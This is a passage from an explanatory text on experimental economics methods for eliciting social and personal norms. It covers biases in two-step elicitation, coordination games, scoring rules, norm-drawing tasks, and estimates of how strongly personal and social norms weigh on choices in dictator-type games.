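The guesses can be distorted too, because people earn the bonus by predicting what others said, even if the others didn't mean it. Suppose everyone knows that only 20 colleagues really support evening emails. An employee who also foresees the 50 insincere answers should guess 70, so her guess no longer shows how many colleagues she believes really support them.

Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024), in *Measuring norms*, tried to provoke this bias in a version of the dictator game. They varied the threat of punishment by third parties who monitored the respondents. In one treatment, the threat gave respondents a reason to misreport what they thought was right. The threat's effect on the results was relatively small and not statistically significant.

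The three economists do not conclude that researchers can ignore the problem, because their exploratory analysis suggests that the bias depends on whether people are aware of a reason to misreport. Charness and colleagues summarise their conclusion as two conditions for the bias: people must know that they could gain by answering falsely in the first step, and they must realise in the second that others had the same incentive. A villager who answers questions about child marriage within earshot of her neighbours could easily meet both. The experiment is therefore more reassuring about studies of dividing money between strangers than about studies of sensitive local norms.

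Plaß's results show how hard the bias is to rule out. Of the 108 people she also asked about giving only 10% or 20%, about 10% called this appropriate, but 28% expected most others to call it appropriate. These answers could mean that people underestimated each other's standards, or that they exaggerated their own and did not expect others to exaggerate as much.

A researcher can check for the bias by comparing the answers of people asked in private with those of people asked where someone might overhear. But promises of secrecy and other protections do not always work. *The Social Desirability Atlas* warns that common remedies can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

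### When people assume that others agree with them

People also tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, a tendency psychologists call the *false consensus* effect. In two-step elicitation, a person's guess about others therefore partly reflects her own view.

A simple model shows what this does to the results. Let *b* be the number of yes answers that people would guess if they ignored their own opinions, and let *w* be the weight they give to their own opinions, between 0 and 1. A person's guess out of 100 is then

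*g = (1 − w)b + w × own answer*,

where a yes counts as 100 and a no as 0. In the example of pluralistic ignorance, 20 employees say yes and *b* is 75. If *w* is 0.2, those who say yes guess 80 and those who say no guess 60. The average guess is (0.2 × 80) + (0.8 × 60), or 64. The gap between what employees think and what they believe others think has shrunk from 55 points to 44. In this model, false consensus always pulls the average guess towards the true number, so it makes pluralistic ignorance look milder than it is.

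False consensus also makes people's own views correlate with their guesses about others, which makes the two harder to separate. For example, employees who support evening emails will tend to guess that many others do too. If they also answer more emails at night, the researcher cannot easily tell whether they are following their own view or responding to what they think others expect.

In this example, the guesses of people who said yes differ by 20 points from those of people who said no. Such a difference is one warning sign that people are projecting their views onto others, but it does not prove that they are. Employees who support the rule may work with others who support it, and so have seen different evidence. Some projection is also reasonable, because a newcomer who knows nothing about her colleagues can treat her own opinion as a small piece of evidence about theirs.

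Görges and Nosenzo argue that payment may reduce false consensus, because people who give too much weight to their own opinion earn less. Plaß's experiment cannot confirm this. The most common rating of a fair share was "very appropriate", so people who held that view would have guessed correctly just by assuming that others agreed with them. A better test would use a question on which most people hold one opinion but wrongly think the majority holds another.

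Another option is to have different people answer the two questions. Huffman and colleagues asked 153 people to guess the ratings given by a separate group of evaluators. The guessers had not just stated their own view, so they may have been less tempted to repeat it. But the researcher can then compare only the two groups, and cannot tell whether the people who reject a norm are the ones who overestimate its support.

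### When every action is acceptable

Some versions of the method ask people to name the single most appropriate action, which can make a norm appear where none exists. Suppose a researcher asks which of five free seats a bus passenger should take. Most people name the window seat because it has a view, and most correctly guess that others named it too. The answers look like a shared and recognised norm, although nobody would mind if the passenger sat elsewhere. Charness and colleagues call this a false positive, meaning that the method indicates a shared normative expectation when all the actions are normatively neutral. *Measuring Norms* (Bogliacino, Aycinena and Kimbrough, 2023) tested everyday situations and found that the coordination game was more robust to such errors.

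The simplest remedy is to ask about each action separately. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bicchieri and Chavez let people mark none, one or several of three actions as fair, then asked them to guess how many others had marked each. On the bus, most people would probably mark all five seats as acceptable.

Asking about each action separately also shows when people think a norm leaves room for choice. When Plaß asked 108 people about both a fair share and a low one, 67% expected most others to call the fair share appropriate and the low share inappropriate, while 24% expected most others to call both appropriate. If she had asked only for the best action, many of the 24% would probably have chosen the fair share, and their answers would have looked the same as those of the 67%.

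A single answer can also hide disagreement about which norm applies. Panizza, Dimant and colleagues found in *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance* that people hold different normative beliefs even about well-known economic games. A guess at the most common answer then leaves out the other views. A count for each action would at least show that those views exist, and the guesses would show whether people know about them.

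## Choosing a measure and catching its errors

A coordination game yields a rating for every action even if the raters misunderstood the task, had the wrong group in mind or knew of no norm, so researchers need ways to recognise a bad measurement. Most published checks concern the coordination game, and Charness and colleagues point out that the great majority use the dictator game, where the norms are strong and well established. A method that passes these checks could still fail on a disputed question.

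### Misunderstanding the task

Huffman and colleagues asked 751 Americans a multiple-choice question about how to answer before they rated anything. Nearly half of those playing the coordination game got it wrong on the first attempt, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who only gave their own evaluation. People who had to guess the ratings of a separate group had an error rate between the two. The most likely mistake is to give one's own opinion instead of predicting the most common answer.

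König-Kersting found similar confusion among 1,228 online participants, who rated the actions in a dictator game under six versions of the instructions. In his first experiment, he asked them afterwards whether their task had been to give their own view or what most people would think. Only 52% answered correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. In his second experiment, people had to answer the question correctly before they could start, and 69% answered it correctly again at the end. Among the paid versions, people understood best when the instructions plainly told them to consider what most people think. With that wording, 63% answered correctly in the first experiment and 79% in the second.

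People who had misunderstood gave much the same ratings as people who had not, so the ratings did not reveal the problem. König-Kersting warns against concluding that understanding doesn't matter. In the dictator game, most people's own views agree with the norm, so they would give the same answer whichever one they reported.

Pluralistic ignorance would make the error visible. Suppose 80% of a group privately reject a rule, but everyone thinks that most others support it. If all the raters understand the task, they will all call obeying the rule appropriate. If 40% misread the task and give their own view, 32% of the answers (0.4 × 0.8) will call obeying the rule inappropriate, and the norm will look contested to the researcher even though everyone believes that most others support it.

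Besides wording the task as a guess about others, researchers can easily add a comprehension question and compare the ratings of people who passed it with those of people who failed. Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, suggest considering whether to exclude those who fail. Excluding them could remove a large, non-random part of the sample, so it is safer to report the results with and without them.

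Even raters who understand the task may be unsure how others will answer. Huffman and colleagues measured how much less appropriate people considered taking than giving, across the five outcomes that favour the dictator. The gap was 0.43 points when people gave their own evaluations, 0.36 when they guessed those evaluations for money, and 0.22 in the paid coordination game. The difference between 0.36 and 0.22 could be due to chance, but 0.22 is clearly smaller than 0.43. Raters who are unsure of one another may fall back on the amounts of money, which are the same in the giving and taking games. Huffman and colleagues think this explains more of the shrinkage than confusion does, and everyone had answered the comprehension question correctly before starting. If they are right, a coordination game tends to understate differences between situations, so the direction of a difference it finds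 is more reliable than the size.

Layout can also shrink the differences between ratings. König-Kersting's average ratings ran only from −0.10 to 0.56, while Krupka and Weber's ran from −0.80 to 0.87 for the same game. He suspects his range was narrower because he showed the actions one at a time in random order, which made them harder to compare. Careless answering would have a similar effect, since random answers average zero. A narrower range also distorts the norm weight. If every rating shrinks by half, the estimated weight per point has to double to explain the same choices, and the group will seem to care more about norms than it does.

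### Whether to pay raters

Payment should make raters try harder and focus on the shared view, but there is little evidence that it increases effort. Neither Huffman and colleagues nor König-Kersting found a significant difference between paid and unpaid ratings. Fallucchi and colleagues tested this again with larger samples. They asked 1,105 people in the United Kingdom to rate the behaviour in three short stories, including one about a student who walks out of a coffee shop with someone else's wallet. About half could earn £1 for each rating that matched the most common one, which is generous for a five-minute study.

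The paid group spent 320 seconds on the study and the unpaid group 305. In the paid group 60% understood the task, compared with 57% in the unpaid group, and 50% remembered the time on a clock mentioned in the wallet story, compared with 46%. The paid group did better on all three measures, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Payment did not make people more tolerant of profit-seeking, which some critics had feared it would. Paid raters judged a company that raised the price of a drug when demand rose slightly more harshly (−0.87) than unpaid raters did (−0.79).

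Payment matters more when raters have a stake in the answer. In another experiment by Fallucchi and colleagues, 2,512 people copied strings of letters and numbers, and nearly all were then randomly assigned to learn that they had done either better or worse than another participant. They rated how appropriate it would be to give a 50p bonus to whoever had done better. Without payment for matching, those who stood to lose the bonus rated this rule 0.63 on average, and those who stood to gain it rated it 0.71. When they could earn £1 for matching, both groups averaged 0.67.

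This self-serving gap is small. It was absent in the first batch of 484 people and clear in the second batch of 1,020. The researchers also recruited people for the paid version later, so participants were not randomly assigned to be paid. Still, the result fits an earlier experiment. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) collected ratings from 114 students in Maastricht, two-thirds of whom had just played the dictator game, and offered €10 for matching another student in the same role. Dictators rated keeping everything at −0.86, recipients at −0.84 and bystanders at −0.81. Dictators who wanted to excuse themselves would have given the most lenient rating, but theirs was the harshest. However, with only 38 students in each role, the experiment could easily have missed a bias as small as the one in the bonus experiment.

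A researcher can look for this bias by checking whether ratings vary with what the raters stand to gain. If they do, she can pay raters for matching each other's answers or ask outsiders instead. Fallucchi and colleagues advise against using two-step elicitation, in which the first answer is unpaid, on people who have just faced the choice.

A suspected bias does not always appear when participants are not paid for matching. Fallucchi and colleagues showed 1,497 men a photograph of either a male or a female researcher, then asked them to rate behaviour such as sexism at work. The men earned nothing for matching, and the researcher's gender made no significant difference to their ratings.

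### Rival focal points

The coordination game rewards any shared answer, so raters could in principle coordinate on something unrelated to a norm. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tried to make this happen. They added faces to the four ratings, from a red frown for "very socially inappropriate" to a green smile for "very socially appropriate", and in one version they enlarged the green smile. In pilot tests, 84% of people said the enlarged face stood out most, and 88% chose it when their only task was to pick the same face as everyone else.

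They then had 773 people rate the dictator's actions with no faces, with equal faces or with the enlarged smile. The faces made no significant difference to ratings of gifts of up to half the money, but they did for gifts of $8 or more. Without faces, 37% called giving away all $10 very appropriate, compared with 53% with equal faces and 52% with the enlarged smile. Raters disagree most about these large gifts, so the faces had an effect only where the norm gave people little to coordinate on.

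The distortion may also have been specific to faces. In a second study, Fallucchi and Nosenzo replaced the faces with three circles and a diamond, and Charness and colleagues report that the distortion did not recur. A smile, unlike a plain shape, suggests approval, which would also explain why faces of equal size had as large an effect as the enlarged one. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2021) conclude from the two studies, which had more than 3,000 participants in total, that the method is robust, especially where the norm is clear.

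More natural cues have not caused much trouble either. Charness and colleagues cite two studies in which a well-known law, or information about what others do, could have served as a rival focal point, and neither study found that it did. Fallucchi and colleagues wrote a cue into one of their stories, in which a doctor ignores a beggar after reading that most people consider this very socially appropriate. Paid and unpaid raters gave almost the same average, 0.29 and 0.28. This shows that paying people does not make them look for such cues. But every rater read the cue, so the experiment can't show whether it shifted the ratings.

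Krupka and Weber's reason for leaving out a neutral answer also looks weaker now. Charness and colleagues describe a working paper that added one and found that raters did not use it as a focal point, and that they may have chosen it because they considered the action neutral. A researcher who suspects that some actions are neither right nor wrong therefore has good reason to include a neutral answer.

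As a diagnostic test, Fallucchi and Nosenzo suggest repeating the measurement with faces on the scale. If the ratings move substantially, the group probably has no clear norm for that action.

### The wrong reference group

Raters told to match "other participants" have to decide who those people are. According to Charness and colleagues, two studies found that people with different social identities, such as Republicans and Democrats, report their own group's norms only if the experimenter makes that identity salient. Without that step, a researcher could find no difference between the two parties' ratings and wrongly conclude that they share a norm.

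To prevent this, the researcher should name the group in the instructions and reward only matches within it. Fallucchi and colleagues recruited only men for their study and told each to match the other men's ratings. In a separate test, 198 men reported that women would be less accepting than men of every behaviour in the study. So people can distinguish between two groups' norms if the question makes clear which group it concerns.

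A simple check is to name the group for a random half of the raters. If their answers differ from the other half's, the question that didn't name the group was measuring some other group's norm. Naming the group can also cause errors, because mentioning a party may lead people to describe a caricature of it. When the raters are outsiders, the researcher should compare their answers with ratings from the group's own members. For example, the 198 men's beliefs about women are evidence of what men expect, not of women's norms.

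### Uncertain norms and several norms at once

All of these checks assume that there is a single norm. But 55% of the Maastricht bystanders called giving away all €10 very appropriate, and 32% called it very inappropriate. Krupka and Weber's raters had split in a similar way.

A wide spread of answers shows that something is wrong with the average but not what. Suppose half of the raters are certain that most people approve of an action and the other half are certain that most disapprove. Now suppose instead that every rater thinks the two equally likely and picks one at random. About half the answers will be positive in both cases, even though the first group holds two confident, conflicting beliefs about its norm and the second doesn't know what its norm is. Each rater gives only one answer per action, so the answers don't show how certain she was.

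Asking her how sure she is of each answer would help. Narrow spreads also need careful interpretation, because an average can be close to −1 or 1 only if nearly everyone chose the same end of the scale. Part of the apparent agreement on extreme actions therefore comes from the scale's limits.

People can also agree about an action for different reasons. *On the stability of norms and norm-following propensity* gives the example of an equal split, which could reflect a norm of generosity or equality. Raters with either norm in mind would approve of giving half. They would disagree about giving everything away, which is generous but very unequal. This may be why the Maastricht bystanders were so divided. Charness and colleagues describe a similar conflict in experiments where people contribute to a common fund. Some outsiders think everyone should give the same amount, others think people should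 give in proportion to their means, and others think everyone should do whatever produces the most money overall.

When two actions both receive high ratings, the group may have one norm that permits both, or two norms that each require a different action. The averages for each action cannot distinguish these cases, but each rater's full set of answers may. If most raters approve of both actions, there is probably one permissive norm. If half approve only of the first and half only of the second, there are probably two norms. Charness and colleagues also describe a more elaborate version of this approach, in which economists grouped raters by their whole pattern of answers and followed the same people over time. They found distinct groups even in the dictator game.

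### Asking for a whole distribution

Several newer methods let people show their doubts, or their beliefs about disagreement, directly. Charness and colleagues review the main ones.

The simplest change to the coordination game is to give each rater 100 tokens. In Schmidt's version, raters consider a dictator with two options, such as keeping €15 of €20 or splitting the €20 equally. For a given division, each rater distributes her tokens among the four appropriateness ratings. She earns €0.20 for every token she put on the rating that received the most tokens on average. A rater who is certain of the norm can put all 100 tokens on one rating and earn up to €20, while one who is unsure can divide them. Schmidt found that people comply less with a norm when they are less certain of it.

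Under this payment scheme, however, the spread of a rater's tokens partly measures her caution as well as her doubt. Suppose she thinks that "somewhat appropriate" has a 60% chance of winning and "somewhat inappropriate" a 40% chance. If she divides her tokens 60–40, she can expect to earn (0.6 × €12) + (0.4 × €8), or €10.40. If she puts them all on the likelier answer, she can expect 0.6 × €20, or €12. A rater who cares only about her average earnings will therefore hide her doubt by betting everything on one answer, while one who dislikes risk will reveal it by spreading her tokens.

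#### The quadratic scoring rule

A *quadratic scoring rule* avoids this problem for people who care only about average earnings, because it pays them most, on average, for stating their true probabilities. In Dimant's method, one set of participants plays a game and says what one should do in it. Others then distribute ten points over the possible actions to show how likely they think it is that an earlier participant recommended each one. They can do the same for what earlier participants actually did, so the method can measure both normative and empirical expectations. The payment is

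*Q = α + 2βp − βS*,

where *p* is the probability that a person put on the answer that turns out to be true, *S* is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she stated, and *α* and *β* set the size of the payment. When both are 0.5, payments run from $0 to $1.

Take someone who believes that three options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and who distributes her points accordingly, as 6, 3 and 1. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so *S* is 0.46. If the first option is true, she earns 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.23, or $0.87. If the second is true, she earns 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.23, or $0.57. This table compares her honest answer with two others she could give:

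| Stated probabilities | First is true | Second is true | Third is true | Average, given her real beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | $0.87 | $0.57 | $0.37 | $0.73 |
| 1, 0, 0 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.60 |
| One third each | $0.67 | $0.67 | $0.67 | $0.67 |

Overstating her confidence would cost her 13 cents on average, and pretending to be ignorant would cost her about 6 cents. In general, a false report costs *β* times the sum of the squared differences between what she believes and what she states.

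The last row also shows how the rule can fail. Reporting equal probabilities guarantees 67 cents, so a cautious person may prefer that to an honest answer that could pay only 37. *Which Expectations to Follow*, a study of a different coordination game, mentions evidence that the rule can pull reported beliefs towards the centre. Someone who reports fairly even probabilities may therefore be uncertain or may be playing safe. Dimant's version asks about confidence separately, which may help to distinguish the two.

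The rule also requires a checkable answer to base payment on, as does the second step of two-step elicitation. The points therefore measure people's beliefs about others' opinions, and measure the norm only indirectly.

#### Paying for overlap

Bogliacino and colleagues introduced a two-step method that pays people for predicting a whole distribution. Each person first divides 100 tokens among the possible actions according to their relative moral worth, then predicts how ten randomly chosen others divided theirs on average. Her chance of a prize depends on how much her prediction overlaps with the true averages. To calculate the overlap, take the smaller of the predicted and true numbers for each action and add them up. If she predicts 60, 30 and 10 and the true averages are 40, 40 and 20, the overlap is 40 + 30 + 10, or 80 out of 100.

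Both this method and Dimant's force people to compare actions, so neither can show whether people approve of an action. A person who thinks all the options are fine would divide the tokens evenly, and so would a person who thinks they are all shameful. Schmidt's raters can express disapproval because they place their tokens on ratings, not actions.

#### The norm-drawing task

None of these methods asks people how many norms they think there are. The *norm-drawing task*, by Panizza, Dimant and colleagues, does so in two steps:

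1. Each person draws one profile for every norm that she thinks exists in a group, up to ten. In each profile she marks every action as appropriate, inappropriate or neither.
2. She estimates how many out of 100 members of the group would endorse each profile. Her chance of a prize depends on how closely her answers overlap with the average of other people's.

For the dictator game, one person might draw three profiles and assign people to each: 60 who approve only of an equal split, 30 who approve of any gift above zero, and 10 who accept everything. A coordination game would have recorded only her guess at the most common rating of each action.

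On average, people reported four to five normative views, both in the dictator game and in another simple task of dividing money. Researchers usually assume a single norm in such situations. The method may account for some of the difference, because people who receive a blank page and an invitation to draw further norms may feel that one is not enough. A researcher can test for this effect by including a situation with an obvious answer, such as whether to push a stranger into the road, and counting how many norms people draw for it.

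The task is also demanding. The designers offered only three ratings because their pilot tests suggested that people would struggle to coordinate with more, and participants may tire if they have many norms to draw. The task's main advantage is that the researcher does not have to know in advance who disagrees with whom. Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2024) used it in *Measuring norm pluralism and perceived polarization in US politics* to study disagreement within and between the two main American parties.

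### Which ratings predict choices best

Researchers would have a strong reason to prefer a measure that reliably predicted behaviour better than the others, but the two main comparisons seem to disagree. Bogliacino and colleagues tested the coordination game, two-step elicitation and their own token method on three versions of the dictator game, and found that coordination-game ratings predicted choices best. Huffman and colleagues found that people's own evaluations predicted behaviour best.

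The second result rests on a narrow margin. Huffman and colleagues fitted the same equation to the choices of Krupka and Weber's 106 students, using ratings from a different method each time. They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. Own evaluations scored 417.8, the paid coordination game 419.6 and paid guesses about others' evaluations 421.5. The gap between the first two means that the equation makes the students' choices about 2.5 times as probable with own evaluations as with the coordination game's ratings. Spread over 106 students, that is an improvement of less than 1% per choice. Huffman and colleagues also tested the fit on the same choices they had used to estimate the weights, which is easier than predicting new ones.

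The studies also compared different sets of measures. In two-step elicitation, researchers normally use the guess about others to measure the norm, so people's own evaluations were probably not among the three measures that Bogliacino and colleagues tested. In both studies, the paid coordination game did better than paid guesses about others. But Huffman and colleagues consider the difference they found inconclusive, and the order reversed in the unpaid versions.

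The choice of games may explain much of the rest. Huffman and colleagues had to predict how choices differ between giving and taking, whereas the other study's three games did not include Krupka and Weber's taking game. Krupka and Weber's own ratings predicted a much smaller rise in equal splits than occurred. The evaluators saw about twice as large a difference between giving and taking as the coordination-game raters did, which gave the evaluators' ratings an advantage on this task. That advantage might have disappeared with three ordinary dictator games.

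The samples differed as well. Huffman and colleagues used ratings from a broad sample of American adults in 2024 to predict choices that students at one university had made more than a decade earlier. If the two groups have different norms, a measure could predict the choices well partly by luck.

People who gave their own evaluations rated what was *socially* appropriate, so the success of those ratings is not evidence that personal norms predict choices better than social norms do. Huffman and colleagues advise against relying on such ratings where norms are controversial. A better test would randomly assign people from one population to the different measures, then use the ratings to predict new choices in several games, including one where most people privately reject the norm.

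### Matching the measure to the question

Until someone runs such a test, the research question is a better guide to choosing a measure than predictive accuracy. Charness and colleagues provide ready-made scripts for the methods they review, so a researcher can try more than one.

| Research question | Suitable measure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| How appropriate does the group consider each action, and does that predict choices? | Paid coordination game | Do people who fail a comprehension question give different ratings? |
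| Do people privately reject a norm that they think others support? | Two-step elicitation | Could people gain by hiding their own view? |
| How sure are people of what the norm is? | 100 tokens divided among the ratings of each action | Do cautious people divide their tokens more evenly? |
| How do people think others' opinions or actions vary? | Ten points and a quadratic scoring rule | Do people who give flat answers also report low confidence? |
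| How many norms do people think there are? | Norm-drawing task | Do people draw several norms even when the answer is obvious? |
| What is the norm on an uncontroversial matter, in a survey with little time or money? | Unpaid question about what most people think | Do answers vary with what people stand to gain? |

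## Estimating the weight of a person's own view against society's

Krupka and Weber's single norm weight can't separate the influence of a person's own view from that of society's. Separating them requires the same person to rate actions by her own opinion and by society's, and then to choose among them. Bašić and Verrina (2024), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, collected both ratings from 250 people in Cologne, who chose among the actions for real money about four weeks later.

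The two economists added a term to the equation:

*u(a) = m × π(a) + γ × S(a) + δ × P(a)*

As before, *π(a)* is the money an action brings and *m* is the weight on money. *S(a)* is how appropriate the person believes society considers the action, and *P(a)* is how appropriate she considers it herself, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The norm weights *γ* and *δ* measure how strongly *S(a)* and *P(a)*, respectively, influence her choice. Krupka and Weber used the group's average rating for every dictator. Bašić and Verrina used each person's own belief about society's view, because someone who misjudges a norm can act only on the norm she thinks exists.

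### Two ratings of the same actions

In the online part, participants rated 40 actions from four games:

- **Dictator game:** the dictator has €10.
- **Dictator game with tax:** the dictator has €12, and 40% of anything she sends is lost. Sending nothing keeps the total as large as possible, while sending €7.50 leaves each player with €4.50.
- **Ultimatum game:** one player offers another part of €10. The responder names the smallest offer she will accept, and if the offer is lower, both get nothing.
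- **Third-party punishment game:** a bystander with €5 sees a dictator give away €0, €2 or €5 out of €10. She can pay €1 to take €3 from the dictator, or €2 to take €6.

Participants judged each action "according to the opinion of the society and independently of your own opinion" for the social norm, and "according to your own opinion and independently of the opinion of others" for the personal norm. Both sets of instructions defined appropriate behaviour as "correct" or "moral" and used the same six-point scale, so a gap between the two ratings can't come from asking what is fair in one case and what is allowed in the other.

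The procedure for the two sets of questions differed only in payment. Participants earned €0.30 for each social rating that matched the most common answer and nothing for their own opinions. They answered the two sets in random order and didn't know while answering the first that a second would follow. They also didn't know that they would later play these games themselves.

The 250 participants came to the laboratory 23 to 30 days later, and 127 of them made their choices in private. The other 123 were told at the start that everyone would have to stand up at the end, give their first name and read aloud their choice in each game. They still chose alone at a screen, so the two groups differed only in whether they expected to reveal their choices to others.

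The two ratings were closely related, with correlations from 0.65 in the dictator game with tax to 0.76 in the punishment game. But they differed in about half of all cases, from 48% in the punishment game to 56% in the dictator game with tax. Some of these differences are probably noise, because a person who rated the same action twice on a six-point scale would not always pick the same point, and Bašić and Verrina counted even a one-point gap as a difference.

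However, some games show large gaps between average personal and social ratings, which noise would not produce. In a separate experiment in Bonn, participants considered a dictator who had earned the €10 by outworking the recipient at a tedious task. On average, they thought society was almost neutral about keeping all of it (−0.02), but they themselves considered it inappropriate (−0.64). They may have wanted to look generous, since they weren't paid for their answers about their own opinions. But in the ordinary dictator game, participants judged keeping everything less harshly (−0.74) than they thought society did (−0.90). Researchers therefore can't obtain personal norms by adding a fixed correction to social ones.

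### The weights in private and in public

Bašić and Verrina estimated the weights with a conditional logit, as Krupka and Weber did. The table shows results for all four games combined, from a model in which the two norm weights can differ between private and public choices. The last two rows show how many euros a person would give up to move from the lowest rating to the highest. These values are new calculations from the published coefficients (twice the norm weight, divided by the money weight).

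| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Money weight | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Social-norm weight | 0.371 | 1.119 |
| Personal-norm weight | 0.895 | 0.986 |
| Value of the full range, social norm | €2.07 | €6.25 |
| Value of the full range, personal norm | €5.00 | €5.51 |

In private, people seem to give their own view more than twice as much weight as society's. When they expected to read their choices aloud, the weight on the social norm tripled, while the weight on the personal norm did not change significantly. The social norm's weight increased in the two dictator games, but the change was not significant in the ultimatum or punishment games. Bašić and Verrina speculate that concern for one's image may affect giving but not punishing.

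The euro values depend partly on the model's assumption that people value money equally in private and in public. When Bašić and Verrina dropped that assumption, the money weight was 0.443 in private and 0.265 in public. The personal-norm weight was nearly the same in both settings (0.933 and 0.944), but its value in euros rose from €4.21 to €7.12 because each euro counted for less in public. A norm's euro value can therefore change solely because the money weight changes.

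The other choice is how to measure the social norm. When Bašić and Verrina replaced each person's belief with the average belief, both norms still predicted choices. But the ranking of the two norms in private reversed, with the full range worth €4.21 for the social norm and €3.43 for the personal norm. This is probably because individual guesses about society contain errors that make the social norm's influence look weaker, and averaging removes many of them. Averaging also removes real differences in what people believe. The data therefore give much stronger support to the claim that both norms predict behaviour than to the claim that personal norms matter more in private.

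Bašić and Verrina tested whether the equation needs both norms by comparing it with versions that had money and only one norm. The two-norm version fitted better in all 20 comparisons, and 17 of the differences were significant at the 5% level. Adding a term almost always improves the fit, so they also used two criteria that penalise extra terms. The Akaike criterion favoured the two-norm version in nine of the ten cases. The Bayesian information criterion, which has a heavier penalty, favoured it in five, the version with only personal norms in four, and the version with only social norms in one.

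The improvement is easier to judge per choice. In private, adding the personal norm to an equation with money and the social norm makes each observed choice about 6.5% more probable on average. Adding the social norm to an equation with money and the personal norm makes it only 1.6% more probable. In public, adding either norm to an equation with money and the other norm makes each choice about 6% more probable. These percentages, also calculated from the published results, suggest that the two ratings contain much of the same information, especially in private.

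### When choices can separate the two weights

If a person's two ratings are the same for every action, the norm terms combine into (*γ* + *δ*) × *S(a)*, and her choices reveal only the sum of the weights. Weights of 0.4 and 0.9 predict the same behaviour as 0.9 and 0.4, or 1.3 and 0, so observing more choices by such people would not help. The problem remains if she rates every action 0.2 higher than society does, because only differences between actions affect her choice. If her own ratings are always half as far from zero as society's, her choices reveal only *γ* + *δ*/2, and the two weights still cannot be estimated separately.

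Data from people who disagree with society solves this problem. For example, suppose two dictators can each either keep €10 or split it equally, and both believe that society rates keeping at −1 and splitting at 1. One agrees with society, while the other considers the two actions equally appropriate. The table shows the odds that each will split the money, first with the private weights above and then with the two norm weights swapped.

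| Dictator's own view | Social 0.371, personal 0.895 | Social 0.895, personal 0.371 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with society | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Considers both actions equally appropriate | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The first dictator would behave the same under either set of weights. The second is much less likely to split under the set that gives more weight to her own view, so only her choices can show which set is right.

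In practice, the two ratings are correlated, though not perfectly, and this makes the estimates less precise. If they were the only predictors, a correlation of 0.76 would make the standard errors about one and a half times as large as with uncorrelated ratings, and a correlation of 0.95 would make them more than three times as large. Bašić and Verrina tested for this problem and found the correlation acceptable.

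Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2021) report an unstable estimate in *Personal norms in the online public good game*. In their experiment, 159 people in Britain contributed tokens to a group fund, then said how much they thought one ought to contribute (their personal norm), how much the others had contributed and how much the others thought one ought to contribute. The personal norm was the strongest predictor of contributions. The weight on what others thought right was positive but not significant when the equation left out the personal norm, and negative and significant when it included all three beliefs. Taken literally, the negative weight means that people give less when they think others expect more of them. Overlap between the beliefs is at least as plausible an explanation, and a weight that changes sign when a related belief is added should not be interpreted on its own.

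Another weakness of relying on people who disagree with society is that they may differ in other ways too. Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping €10 may also be short of money. The equation gives everyone the same weight on money, so it would attribute some of the effect of her need for cash to her personal norm.

A researcher can avoid comparing different people by changing what one person believes about others. If that person's view of society changes but their own view does not, their two ratings diverge. Researchers can also create a conflict between a person's own view and what other people do. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* describes an experiment by Capraro and Rand in which the personal norm favoured one action but the most common behaviour was another. Participants tended to follow the personal norm.

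When people play repeated rounds, they see what others do, and their beliefs change without any instruction from the researcher. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues, 2024) analyses experiments in Spain and China in which groups of six played one round a day for four or five weeks. They either drew on a shared resource or contributed to preventing a collective loss. Every day, participants reported what they thought right (their personal norms), what they expected others to do and what they expected others to think right. Because each person played 28 to 35 rounds, the researchers could estimate a separate set of weights for each participant and then average them. Personal norms had the largest or second-largest weight in every experiment, and material payoffs had the smallest or second-smallest.

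Even a month of data does not guarantee enough variation. When one person's beliefs moved too closely together, Gavrilets and colleagues used ridge regression, which stabilises estimates by shrinking them but can't recover a distinction that the person's answers never showed. In some sessions, participants also saw a daily message that the group would earn most if each person put 14 points into the common account. The number never changed, so the researchers could not estimate how much weight the message had in people's decisions.

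The order in which predictors enter an analysis also affects how much each appears to explain. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, the original study of one of these games, found that people's expectations about others explained 22% of the variation in contributions. Adding personal norms raised this to 31%. Because expectations were entered first, they were credited with all the variation that either predictor could explain, so the extra nine points understate the influence of personal norms.

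Making choices public changes the weight on a rating but leaves the rating unchanged. If everyone's own rating matched the rating they expected from society, researchers could infer from greater generosity in public that the sum of the two weights had risen, but not which weight had risen. Bašić and Verrina could attribute the increase to the social norm only because their participants' two ratings differed.

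### What the personal ratings might be measuring instead

Participants might have rated actions by how much they would like to take them, in which case the personal-norm weight would show only that people choose what they prefer. Bašić and Verrina tried to prevent this by asking about a hypothetical "Person A" and by not telling participants that they would later face the same decisions. They also checked the data for signs that participants had rated actions this way.

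Money and the social norm both improve the predictions when added to the personal ratings, which suggests that the ratings don't capture everything a person cared about. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a six-point rating from a month earlier would be a rough record of anyone's preferences. Money could therefore still improve the predictions even if participants had reported exactly what they wanted.

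More tellingly, participants chose the action they had rated highest in only 52% of cases, and in 23% they chose from the lower half of their own ranking. Bašić and Verrina also removed each person's top-rated actions and estimated the weights again. Across all four games, the personal norm still predicted choices among the remaining actions, with a weight of 0.70. In the two dictator games taken separately, the evidence was borderline or absent.

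A further check looks for personal ratings that money and social approval can't explain. Suppose a dictator thinks society most approves of giving €5. If she cares only about money and social approval, she should never prefer to give €7, which costs her more and earns less approval. In 13% of cases across the four games, participants' highest personal rating fell outside the range that these two motives could explain, and the personal norm predicted what they did in those cases too. This rules out the version of the objection in which the ratings merely combine money and the social norm. But a dictator might also rate €7 highest because she enjoys helping strangers, and the check can't distinguish that from a conviction that giving €7 is right.

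#### Consistency with earlier answers

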